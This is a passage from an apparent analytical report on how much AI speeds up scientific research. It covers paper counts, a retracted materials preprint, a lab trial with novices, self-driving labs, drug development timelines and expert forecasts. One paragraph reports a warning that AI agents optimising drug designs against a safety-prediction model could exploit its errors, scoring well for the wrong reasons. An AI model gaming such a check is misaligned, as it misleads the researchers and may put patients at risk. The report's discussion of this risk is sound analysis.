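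The range of topics is narrower because AI is used mostly where there is a lot of data. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was strongly related to how much data existed on a topic, but had almost no relation to how popular or well funded the topic was. A slow science that gets a few hundred data points a year from ageing mice therefore has less to gain from this kind of AI than a field with millions of images.

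### Faster writing

Scientists who took up language models for drafting produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background, according to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026). The study covers about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024.

If AI only speeds up writing, Amdahl's law gives the minimum share of time that writing must have taken up. A 23.7% increase in papers requires the time spent on each paper to fall by at least 19%, and an 89.3% increase requires a fall of at least 47%. Few scientists spend half of a project writing, so at the upper end the additional papers probably contain less research each. Consistent with this, the study found that complex writing, which used to be a sign of a good paper, is a sign of a worse one among papers written with language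 models. From October 2026, the preprint server arXiv allowed each person only two new submissions a month, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates language model use from changes in word frequencies in 1.1 million papers from 2020 to September 2024. Signs of use were more common in shorter papers, in crowded research areas and among people who post papers often. Some of the scientists who took up language models were therefore probably already writing more papers than their colleagues.

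Fields are also hard to compare. The same analysis found the largest and fastest growth in computer science and less in mathematics. But *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) notes that journals in computational fields often publish faster than biomedical and clinical ones, so a change in writing habits shows up there earlier. This can make biology seem further behind than it is.

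Even an accurate count of papers would not measure a field's speed-up. Requarth argues that universities and funders reward papers, grants and citations because they are easy to count, and that AI helps scientists produce more of them. A laboratory can triple its paper count by splitting one study into three papers, without learning anything more.

### A result that spread before anyone had checked it

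None of these studies assigned AI to scientists at random. In late 2024, a preprint seemed to fill this gap. Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote that a large American company had given more than 1,000 of its scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

The claim would have been important evidence on how far AI can speed up a physical science. Prominent economists praised the preprint and newspapers reported on it before any other researcher had seen the data. The preprint did not name the company. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the preprint to be removed from public view.

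*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), published ten months after the announcement, still cites the preprint as evidence that AI mainly helps scientists with good judgement, and for the idea that AI draws research towards topics with plenty of data. The paper's own contribution is a mathematical model of how companies choose research projects. The model's equations don't use the preprint's numbers, but the preprint partly motivates the assumption that research loses originality when companies rely too heavily on AI. Hao and colleagues provide independent evidence for the link between AI and abundant data, but the 44% figure has no remaining support.

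The AlphaFold studies reach different conclusions, but they use the same public archive, so other researchers can repeat the calculations and find out why, which nobody could do with the preprint. Forecasters should therefore give little weight to a speed-up that a single company or author reports from private data, including the figures that AI companies publish about their own research.

### Does the order of fields fit the bottleneck view?

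Research output in fields that have taken up AI broadly follows the predicted order. Mathematics has seen a burst of results, while AlphaFold has not led to a visible increase in drug research. But this comparison is weak evidence, because output is measured in proofs for mathematics and in drug tests for medicine. There are also only three groups of fields, so a random guess would put them in the right order one time in six.

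Protein science provides a better test, because researchers at every stage received the same predictions on the same day. The effect gets weaker at stages further from computation, which is the pattern bottlenecks would produce. AlphaFold let researchers get a first structural model with almost no effort, and crystallographers soon used the models in their own work. Biologists shifted towards proteins that had newly gained a predicted structure, but tests of possible drugs on these proteins did not increase.

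A delay would produce the same pattern, since drug researchers usually wait until biologists have learned what a protein does. If AlphaFold's benefits are only delayed, drug tests on the proteins whose structures it revealed should start to rise in the coming years, as research on their role in disease accumulates. If tests stay flat even for proteins with a well-established role in disease, something other than a lack of structures or biological knowledge must be holding them back.

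AI adoption does not follow the order. Mathematicians use language models for writing less than computer scientists do, although both can do much of their research on a computer. Among the six natural sciences that Hao and colleagues studied, the share of AI papers grew most in biology, about 52-fold since 1980, and least in geology, about 11-fold. Adoption shows where scientists find AI useful for some part of their work, but that part may take up little of a project's time.

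Scientists also tend to adopt AI first where it helps most, which makes early cases a poor guide to later ones. Protein structure prediction had a precise goal, half a century of public data and a regular competition to measure progress. Few other problems in biology have all three. For many of the rest, such as how a drug affects ageing, researchers would first have to collect the data through the slow experiments that AI is supposed to speed up.

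## Laboratory experiments and drug trials

Counts of papers and protein structures are only indirect evidence about slow experiments. The most direct test is to randomly give some people in a laboratory access to AI and record what everyone achieves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test, with 153 people.

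### A trial with novices

Between June and August 2025, the participants, who had almost no laboratory experience, spent 39 four-hour sessions in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone on five tasks. Three of these, including growing cells and assembling pieces of DNA, formed a core sequence that represented a longer virology workflow, because the trial was partly about biosecurity. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

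Only four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) finished the core sequence. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

In the cell-growing task, 69% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that chance could just about explain. Those with language models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Neither success rates nor times differed clearly for the other tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to pool all the tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect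 and some harm.

AI seems to have helped people start more than finish. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. The AI group also asked for materials sooner, but didn't ask for the right ones more often, partly because the models often made mistakes in the task that required analysing DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Someone who has never seen healthy cells under a microscope may well learn more from a video than from a description.

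### From novices to experienced biologists

The figure of 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how much faster biologists will work. An experienced biologist would succeed at most of these tasks anyway, so the gain would have to be in time, and the only clear time saving in the trial was the six days for cell growth.

Pearl and Bareinboim's formula can't extend the trial's results to experts, because it only reweights results for groups in the trial, which excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. As far as the data can show, novices who knew slightly more biology gained about as much from AI as the rest, but that is weak evidence about people with ten years of practice. Experts may gain less because they already know most of the information a model provides, or more because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers.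 Hong and colleagues suggest that these skills could explain why AI has done better in projects with trained researchers.

Newer models are probably better at some of the tasks that went wrong. Analysing a DNA sequence is computer work, which models have become much better at since mid-2025. Keeping a steady hand and noticing when cells look unhealthy are not computer work, although a model with a camera feed might help spot unhealthy cells.

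The trial's more lasting finding is that written tests were poor predictors of results at the bench. The models of mid-2025 outperformed experts on several written biology tests but helped novices only modestly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap for AI agents that operate an atomic force microscope, which probes a surface with a tiny tip. Agents that were good at answering questions about the field were not reliably good at running the instrument.

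### How a self-driving laboratory works

Robots avoid the problem of clumsy novices. In a self-driving laboratory, software also decides what the robots do next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the loop:

1. The software represents what is known so far, usually as a statistical model that links experimental conditions to results.
2. It selects the next experiment or batch of experiments.
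3. It translates them into instructions that the equipment can follow.
4. The equipment carries them out.
5. The software collects and analyses the data.
6. It updates the model and starts again.

Most of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, or something close to it, to choose experiments. For each untried recipe, the algorithm predicts a result and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It then selects recipes whose predicted results are good or very uncertain. A laboratory trying to make a stronger alloy, for example, might start with very different mixtures and later test small variations of the best.

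Researchers measure how much this helps with the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target divided by the number the algorithm needs. The usual reference is picking recipes at random. If the target is a recipe among the best 1%, random picking needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one, because the chance that all 69 miss is 0.99^69, or about 0.5. An algorithm that needs 23 has an acceleration factor of 3.

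*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects 33 acceleration factors from published studies. They range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tend to be higher when a recipe has more ingredients or settings to vary. Only seven come from physical experiments with both methods. Most of the others come from replaying old data, where the computer looks up each result instead of running a new experiment.

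### Why the baseline matters

Random picking is a weak baseline. Only two of the 33 figures compare an algorithm with human researchers, and both are 1.3. In one, people needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and the algorithm needed 10. This was an easy problem with one setting to vary, so the result probably understates what an algorithm can do on harder problems.

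Another study that Adesiji and colleagues describe compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists at raising the yield of the same reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher in the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the algorithm had overtaken them on average, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The acceleration factor depends on the target yield. It is below 1 for a decent yield and has no upper limit for the best possible yield, because the chemists never reached it.

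The target matters with other baselines too. One laboratory searched for the toughest version of a small printed structure and compared its algorithm with a fixed grid of designs. The algorithm's acceleration factor was 18 when the target was the best design on the grid, and 56 when it was the best design the algorithm had found. An easy target limits how large the factor can be. Random picking needs only seven experiments for a better than even chance of finding a recipe in the top 10%, so no algorithm can be more than seven times as efficient at reaching that target.

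An acceleration factor from a paper is of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know the target and what the laboratory would otherwise have done. A chemist with 20 years of experience doesn't pick recipes at random, so a factor measured against random selection can overstate how much time that chemist would save.

### Fewer, parallel and shorter experiments

Adesiji and colleagues report in their survey that self-driving laboratories reach top results six times faster than random sampling, where "faster" means with fewer experiments. Whether that saves time depends on how many experiments the laboratory can run at once.

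Suppose random picking needs 60 experiments and an algorithm that learns from each result needs 10. If the algorithm has to choose 10 at a time, it can't learn within a batch, so assume it needs 20. The table gives the shortest time to the answer, in cycle times.

| Experiments the laboratory can run at once | Random picking | Algorithm | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
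| 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the laboratory can test all 60 recipes at once, so the algorithm saves no time. It could still save money by running two batches of ten, which takes a third of the samples but two cycles instead of one. That is clearly worthwhile for a reaction that takes an hour, but for a 16-month mouse study it means waiting 32 months to save on mice. Learning between experiments is most useful where experiments are quick, and slow sciences have more reason to test many things at once.

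Neither approach shortens an experiment. A faster measurement would, and it would save time in every row of the table.

### Six rounds in six months

One of the largest recent examples is a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs an automated laboratory over the internet. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. The model designed plates of several hundred small reactions, robots ran them, and the results went back to the model. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The best mixture made a test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best previously published result, $698.

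The six rounds took six months. Each reaction was meant to run for 20 hours, so if all the plates in a round run side by side, the reactions account for five days, under 3% of the project. Most of the remaining time went on other steps, and a better organised laboratory could in principle do the same work many times faster. If each reaction had taken three weeks, the six rounds would have included four months of waiting that no reorganisation could remove.

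The paper also reports that between rounds people changed stock solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had requested, and improved both the DNA and the cell extract. Before the fourth round they gave the model a web browser, data analysis tools and the paper that reported the existing record. Results then jumped, and nobody can say which change caused it. Nobody gave a team of chemists or a simpler algorithm the same robots and the same number of reactions, so the project has no acceleration factor. The $698 figure comes from another laboratory's publication.

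OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the new record took three rounds and two months once the model had these tools. OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that people had to supervise the handling of materials.

### A month for a new reaction

Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one worked on a similar timescale. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, and Molecule.one's own system came up with an idea for a new reaction within three days. Robots then tested it. According to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* ("AI brings 'alien science' closer"), the project began on 2 October, and on 12 October the system planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes.

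Almost all of these experiments failed. Neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed that two ingredients used in nearly every one were incompatible. One experiment happened to leave out the problematic ingredient, and it worked. With a replacement for that ingredient, 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded, and by 1 November the team had shown that the reaction works with a broad range of starting materials.

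Finding a reaction and testing it this widely in a month is impressive, but we can't calculate a speed-up without a comparison project. The failed batch also shows a limit of throughput. Because all 384 experiments had the same mistake, they provided about as much evidence as one experiment would have on whether the idea worked at all. Running experiments in parallel helps most if they would fail for different reasons. A chemist who ran a few trial reactions first might have found the problem in a day.

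### How much the robots do alone

Most such systems still need people for some of the physical work, and how much varies by field. In Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues' *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), a Google team connected Co-Scientist, its hypothesis-generating system, to a partly automated reactor to find a safer way to make a family of very thin materials. TechFeed, a Japanese news service, reports that it took 25 rounds of human feedback to get a layered material close to the target, and the team has yet to confirm its atomic structure. In the same paper, Co-Scientist works with people in biology and by itself in computer science, so it is less independent when the work is more physical.

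Other systems have similar limits. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built AutoLabs, which turns a chemist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot. According to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*, the robot could fully carry out two of the five test experiments. A system for studying yeast at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden generated 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that researchers then chose hypotheses about five of these amino acids for robots to test, and that people still did some of the physical work.

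It also takes time to establish what automated laboratories have discovered. A-Lab, a robotic system for making inorganic materials, became well known for the number of new materials it reportedly made. In January 2026, a published correction revised the claims about how new the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore cites A-Lab only as proof that robots, databases and algorithms can work together.

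### Who gets credit for the speed

Some of the most quoted speed-ups in biology compare an AI system's answer with the years that people spent on the same problem. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team took most of a decade to work out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how he gave the problem to Co-Scientist before his team had published the result. Two days later the system returned five possible explanations, with his ranked first.

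*Google AI 'co-scientist' can reduce early hypothesis generation from weeks to days* (Buntz, 2025) repeats Google's comparison of 2 days with more than 10 years. The ten years include the experiments Penadés's team ran to prove its hypothesis, whereas in two days Co-Scientist produced only the hypothesis, in response to a question that a leading expert knew how to ask. If finding the hypothesis took two of the ten years and the experiments took eight, having it on the first day would have made the project 1.25 times as fast. If the experiments were mostly attempts to find the right hypothesis, the gain would be much larger. Penadés would know which is closer to the truth, and his reaction suggests that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved him years.

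In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, because a model can contribute something new to a project that is already far along. But they imply very different speed-ups. If, for illustration, Claude's part took a week and the group would have needed another six months without it, comparing that week with the four years gives a speed-up of about 200. For the whole project, the time falls from 54 months to a little over 48, a speed-up of about 1.1.

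For a single discovery, only the people involved know when the timing started and what they would have done next. A forecaster can still ask three questions about a claimed speed-up: whether the time counted includes earlier work on the problem, whether it includes the experiments, and who made the estimate. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, has a system called Kosmos that reportedly does six months of research in a day, but Blekhman notes that this figure comes from estimates by early users.

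AI could help scientists choose better experiments, which may matter more than working faster but is harder to measure as time saved. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Google DeepMind reports that he picked two and the AI system Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did. This is encouraging, but five drugs are too few to show that the AI chooses better. If the two working drugs had been distributed at random among the five, both would have been among the AI's three 30% of the time.

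Researchers can also change the experiment an AI proposes. FutureHouse's Robin suggested a treatment for a common cause of blindness and an experiment to test it. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay pointed out that the researchers saved time by replacing the cells Robin had specified with a more convenient type. Convenient cell tests often have low predictive validity.

### One AI-designed drug, from start to patients

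Drug development is the clearest example of what happens after a good idea, because regulators require companies to test drugs in people. The pulmonary fibrosis candidate that took 18 months to find is now called rentosertib. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. The table gives approximate dates from the company's announcements.

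| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a target and a molecule | August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 |
| Animal tests and preparation for trials | February to November 2021 | 9 |
| Safety trials in healthy volunteers, up to the first patient in the next trial | November 2021 to June 2023 | 19 |
| Trial in 71 patients, up to the first results | June 2023 to November 2024 | 17 |

The search took less than a third of the 63 months. If it had taken five years, as such searches often do, the drug would have reached the same point after 105 months, so the overall speed-up to that point is about 1.7. This figure falls as later trials add time that AI has not shortened.

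The rentosertib trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with most doses as with a placebo. It also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs, which falls steadily in this disease. Over 12 weeks, this rose by 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose (uncertainty range +11 to +186) and fell by 20 in the 17 on a placebo (−116 to +76), so the two ranges overlap. The trials that established the two older drugs for the disease followed patients for about a year. A convincing trial of rentosertib would probably need to last at least that long and include several hundred patients.

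A compound found quickly can still be dropped early in testing. In 2020 the British company Exscientia announced a compound for obsessive-compulsive disorder that it had found in under a year, compared with the usual four and a half years. Its Japanese partner dropped the compound after the first trial in people.

### Do AI-derived drugs fail less often?

A faster search for drugs matters less if the drugs fail in trials as often as before. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted the results of companies built around AI. Of 24 candidates that had completed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded. Of ten that had completed phase 2, the first real test of benefit, four succeeded. The trade association BIO found success rates of 52% in phase 1 and 29% in phase 2 for the whole industry between 2011 and 2020.

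The phase 1 result is probably a real difference, although companies decide for themselves what counts as success, and the list includes old drugs, whose safety was already partly known, that AI matched to new diseases. Four successes out of ten in phase 2 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, so AI could be better than the industry, equal or worse. This pattern would make sense if AI has learned to design molecules that the body tolerates but is no better at choosing their targets. Choosing targets requires knowledge of disease, most of which comes from slow experiments.

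The record of AI drugs in later trials also depends on what counts as an AI drug. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported that its psoriasis drug zasocitinib had met its main goals in two phase 3 trials, the large trials that companies need for approval. An American company, Nimbus, had found the molecule with a combination of physical simulation and machine learning, so it counts as a late-stage success for AI drugs unless the term is reserved for generative AI. Other AI drugs have failed. Recursion, an American company that uses AI to analyse images of cells, dropped a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels in 2025, when longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

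Fewer failures in trials would help more than faster searches for drug candidates. By BIO's figures, 7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. If the phase 1 success rate rose to 87.5% and everything else stayed the same, 13% would. If the phase 2 success rate also rose to 40%, 18% would, or 2.3 times as many drugs from the same number of candidates. Each drug would still take as long as before, but where companies try one candidate after another for a disease, they would find a treatment much sooner, because they would need between five and six attempts on average instead of almost 13.

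### What a faster search does to the whole path

*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimates that a typical successful drug takes 13.5 years to develop: 4.5 years to find a molecule, one for preclinical tests, 6.5 for the three phases of trials and 1.5 for the regulator's review.

| Change | Whole path | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 years | 1 |
| Search takes half as long | 11.25 years | 1.2 |
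| Search takes 18 months, as with rentosertib | 10.5 years | 1.3 |
| Search takes no time | 9 years | 1.5 |
| Trials take half as long | 10.25 years | 1.3 |
| Search and trials both take half as long | 8 years | 1.7 |

Halving the search time therefore makes the whole path 1.2 times as fast, and patients get the drug a little over two years earlier. BIO's more recent figures put the time from the start of phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years, not eight. The whole path then takes 16 years, and halving the search time makes it only 1.16 times as fast.

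Even if discovery were instant, the speed-up would be far less than tenfold. A tenfold speed-up would require the whole path to a new drug to take about 16 months, but rentosertib's small trial alone took 17 months.

### Shorter trials

Most of the time a drug trial takes could be shortened. Patients in the rentosertib trial took the drug for 12 weeks, but the trial ran for 17 months. Zasocitinib's trials took about two years, although the main result was assessed after 16 weeks of treatment. Most of the remaining time is spent setting up hospitals to take part, finding patients, collecting their data and following some of them for longer to check safety. Rentosertib's 71 patients came from about 20 hospitals, or three or four patients per hospital.

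Good organisation can make recruitment much faster. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments recruited more than 11,000 hospital patients in under three months in 2020, using one short protocol for the whole country and very little paperwork. Like the vaccine trials, it was helped by a disease that filled hospitals everywhere at once, so trials for rare or slow diseases could not recruit as quickly. Tomašev and colleagues think AI could help to find and keep volunteers, but they expect limited gains because some people live far from trial centres and others distrust them.

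Some companies propose replacing part of the placebo group with a computer's prediction of how those patients would have fared. With this method, the rentosertib trial could have done without up to 17 of its 71 patients. If recruitment took 14 of the trial's 17 months, recruiting a quarter fewer patients would save about three months. But the predictions have to be accurate. The placebo group's measured loss was 20 millilitres, but the true change could have been anywhere from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76, and a model with errors that large could make a useless drug look effective.

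Tomašev and colleagues raise a related objection to using old health records in place of trials. The records cover what happened to patients under past conditions, and doctors had reasons for treating some patients and not others. Such data can suggest which drugs to test but do not establish that a drug caused an improvement.

A trial can also end earlier if it measures something that changes before patients get better or worse, such as the size of a tumour. This would shorten the cycle time itself, which few of the proposals here would do. But a drug can improve the early measure and still harm patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. When researchers later compared deaths in a trial, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo. AI could help find better early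 measures by searching data on many thousands of patients. Researchers would still need completed trials to show that a new measure predicted the later outcome, and for slow diseases those trials take years.

### Computers instead of animals

Regulators have begun to accept alternatives to animal tests. A US law of December 2022 removed the requirement to test every drug in animals before testing it in people. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal tests for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of protein drugs, in favour of computer models of toxicity and tests on human cells.

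Replacing animal tests with a computer model would have a small direct effect on speed. Paul and colleagues estimate that preclinical tests take one of the 13.5 years needed to develop a drug, so eliminating that year would speed up development by a factor of 1.08. The indirect effect could be larger if the model predicted a drug's effects in humans better than mice do, because fewer drugs would then fail in trials.

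Tomašev and colleagues warn of a particular danger in letting AI agents design drugs against a model that predicts safety. Agents are very good at finding solutions that score well for the wrong reasons, so an agent searching millions of molecules may find the few that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. Animal tests can mislead researchers too, but they are too slow to run on millions of candidates in search of such errors. So a model that is about as accurate as an animal test on ordinary drug candidates could do worse on molecules that an AI system chose because the model predicted they would be safe.

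## Estimates by scientists and forecasters

Nobody has yet run a whole biomedical project with the AI systems that forecasters have in mind, so many forecasts rest on people's judgement. Laboratory scientists know how long their projects take, and AI researchers know what their systems can do. Professional forecasters have track records that others can check, but they usually work in neither field. The value of an estimate therefore depends on which part of the question its author knows about.

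### A forecast built from published speed-ups

Hebenstreit and colleagues made the most explicit forecast for biomedicine. They collected 20 speed-ups from 16 publications that had appeared by March 2025, eight for mental work and 12 for physical work. Five of the speed-ups for mental work were between 1.3 and 3 times, and the other three were between 130 and 225 times. The team used the collected figures to build two scenarios. In one, present AI makes all work twice as fast. In the other, a future system makes mental work 100 times as fast and physical work 25 times as fast.

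Hebenstreit and colleagues consider a factor of 100 cautious because it is lower than any in the upper cluster. But that cluster covers only encyclopedia-style articles, one type of genetic data analysis and studies done entirely on a computer, while the scenario also applies the factor to ethics approval and choosing hypotheses.

The evidence for physical work is weaker. Of the eight speed-ups of 20 times or more, three measure throughput, two are projections, and one covers only the heating of a material. Another is an anecdote about a doctoral student who used robots to repeat years of earlier work in a week, but repeating experiments is easier than finding out which ones to do. The last comes from a company that rents out an automated laboratory. It claims to produce data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months, but to shorten the time to publication only by about half, from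 1.96 years to one.

### How the waiting time decides the result

Hebenstreit and colleagues calculate the length of a project with a simple formula:

total time = compressible time / speed-up + irreducible time

The imagined 36-month project consists of 24 months of mental work and 12 in the laboratory. In the future scenario, it takes 3.6 months, a speed-up of 10, if three of the laboratory months are waiting time that cannot be shortened. If all 12 are, it takes 24/100 + 12 = 12.24 months, a speed-up of 2.9. The table gives the project's length for other waiting times, with the speed-up in brackets.

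| Irreducible months | Present AI | Future AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months (2.0) | 0.7 months (50) |
| 3 | 19.5 months (1.8) | 3.6 months (10) |
| 6 | 21 months (1.7) | 6.5 months (5.6) |
| 12 | 24 months (1.5) | 12.2 months (2.9) |

The waiting time hardly matters for present AI, so people who disagree about it can still agree on forecasts for the next few years. It matters more than anything else for the future system. If three months of waiting cannot be shortened, even infinitely fast AI and robots could make the three-year project at most 12 times as fast.

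Hebenstreit and colleagues assume that biologists keep their present methods. They don't account for simulations that replace experiments or better choices that make some experiments unnecessary. Either could raise the speed-up above these figures.

### What eight biomedical researchers thought

To check their assumptions, Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight scientists who had led studies published in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*. Each answered questions about one finished project. These projects took between 36 and 118 months, with an average of 72, twice as long as the imagined one. On average, about 20 months went to laboratory work, 14 to the publication process and 12 to data analysis.

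The scientists then imagined that everyone involved, including journals and ethics committees, had extremely capable AI. All seven who answered the question on experiment design thought a hundredfold speed-up was too high. Seven of the eight also thought the estimates were too high for hypotheses and for laboratory work. But five of the eight found a hundredfold speed-up plausible for data analysis.

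These answers are less pessimistic than they sound. Most of the scientists who found a figure too high called it a "moderate" overestimate, and nobody asked them for their own figure. Someone who considers 25 moderately too high might have 15 in mind, or five. The scientists had seen a table of published speed-ups before answering, which may have pulled their judgement upwards.

Their answers still allow a rough forecast. For data analysis, writing, publication and ethics approval, more than half of those who answered found a hundredfold speed-up plausible or even too low. These four tasks took 35 of the average project's 72 months. If AI makes them 100 times faster and everything else takes as long as before, the average project becomes 1.9 times as fast. If everything else also becomes twice as fast, the project becomes 3.8 times as fast. If journals keep their present pace, these figures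 drop to 1.4 and 2.2.

All eight rated the scientific community's ability to take up new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. They disagreed about biological and physical waiting times, which four rated as major or crucial and two as minor or insignificant. Each had a particular project in mind, so the disagreement may reflect real differences between projects. One scientist, for example, had taken blood from 200 people, which AI could not have sped up.

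Another scientist had spent 12 months of laboratory work optimising the wrong thing. Avoiding that mistake would have made a project of average length 1.2 times as fast without any new equipment. The scientist doubted that an AI with human-level judgement would have noticed the error, and advised readers not to give these predictions much weight.

### AI researchers on their own field

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports how five current or former employees of leading AI companies answered a similar question about machine learning, where experiments are much quicker. In March 2024, interviewers asked them to imagine a company replacing each member of staff with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much thinking, while its computing power would grow at the usual rate.

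| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of the field over the longer term | Speed-up of experiments from better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2–2.5 (ten years of progress in four or five) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 (five years in 18 months) | Less than 2 |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly far more | 20 (60 years in three) | 2–4 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5–3.3 (ten years in three or four) | 2–5 |
| 5 | No estimate | 5–10 (ten years in one or two) | 1.1–1.15 |

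Even with 900 times as much thinking, the highest estimate for the field is 20. Most of the five said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. If they are right, the same increase in thinking would probably do less for a science with slower experiments, unless its researchers now choose their experiments much less well.

The five people disagreed widely on how much better experimental design would help. One argued that competent researchers already choose well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can learn from past experiments. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI might pick more of those. In the invented mouse study, a gain of 1.1 in running experiments raises the overall speed-up from 1.3 to 1.4, and a gain of 5 raises it to 4.2. A forecaster who relied on them could therefore justify predicting either a small speed-up or a large one.

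One of the five researchers spoke directly about other fields, saying that robotics, protein research and the control of fusion reactors all need data from the physical world, which would arrive extremely slowly compared with the available thinking. The researcher would use the extra thinking to design laboratories that return results faster, and expected them to look quite different from laboratories built for people.

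Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers about the following five years. Two expected AI agents to program and run experiments from plain descriptions, which could automate half or more of their own work. Another considered a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, Anthropic's figures for code and for tasks that Claude leads are closer to the first two researchers' forecast, although a company's own figures are weak evidence.

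All eight expected AI to automate coding and debugging before it could form hypotheses or interpret results. They described hypotheses as vital but quick to produce, and engineering as the slow part. The biomedical scientists also spent only about 5% of their time on ideas. The two fields differ in how researchers spend the rest of their time, and an AI that programs well saves much more of it in machine learning.

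In September 2026, Chan and 21 colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper whose central calculation is summarised in a Chinese news report, 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* ("Hinton's first paper on self-improving AI"). If AI research becomes fully automatic and returns to research effort stay as high as they were in three areas of past AI work, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

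The calculation covers AI research only. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos* ("A report analyses the risks"), the paper predicts that such an acceleration would bring scientific and medical benefits sooner, and describes its evidence as preliminary, mixed and partly indirect. The 董 report contrasts AI research with chemistry, biology and manufacturing, where work involves waiting. This is a reason not to apply the five-week figure to those fields.

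### Forecasting panels on science and medicine

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs a panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that one of the first three surveys covered scientific discovery, and that experts typically spent 44 minutes on each.

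According to Aigazine, the experts saw a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude has since made a major improvement on decades-old work on one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Axios also suggests that AI's progress in mathematics could speed up medicine and engineering. We can't test that idea with the panel's forecast, because mathematical proofs, unlike medical treatments, don't have to be tried on patients.

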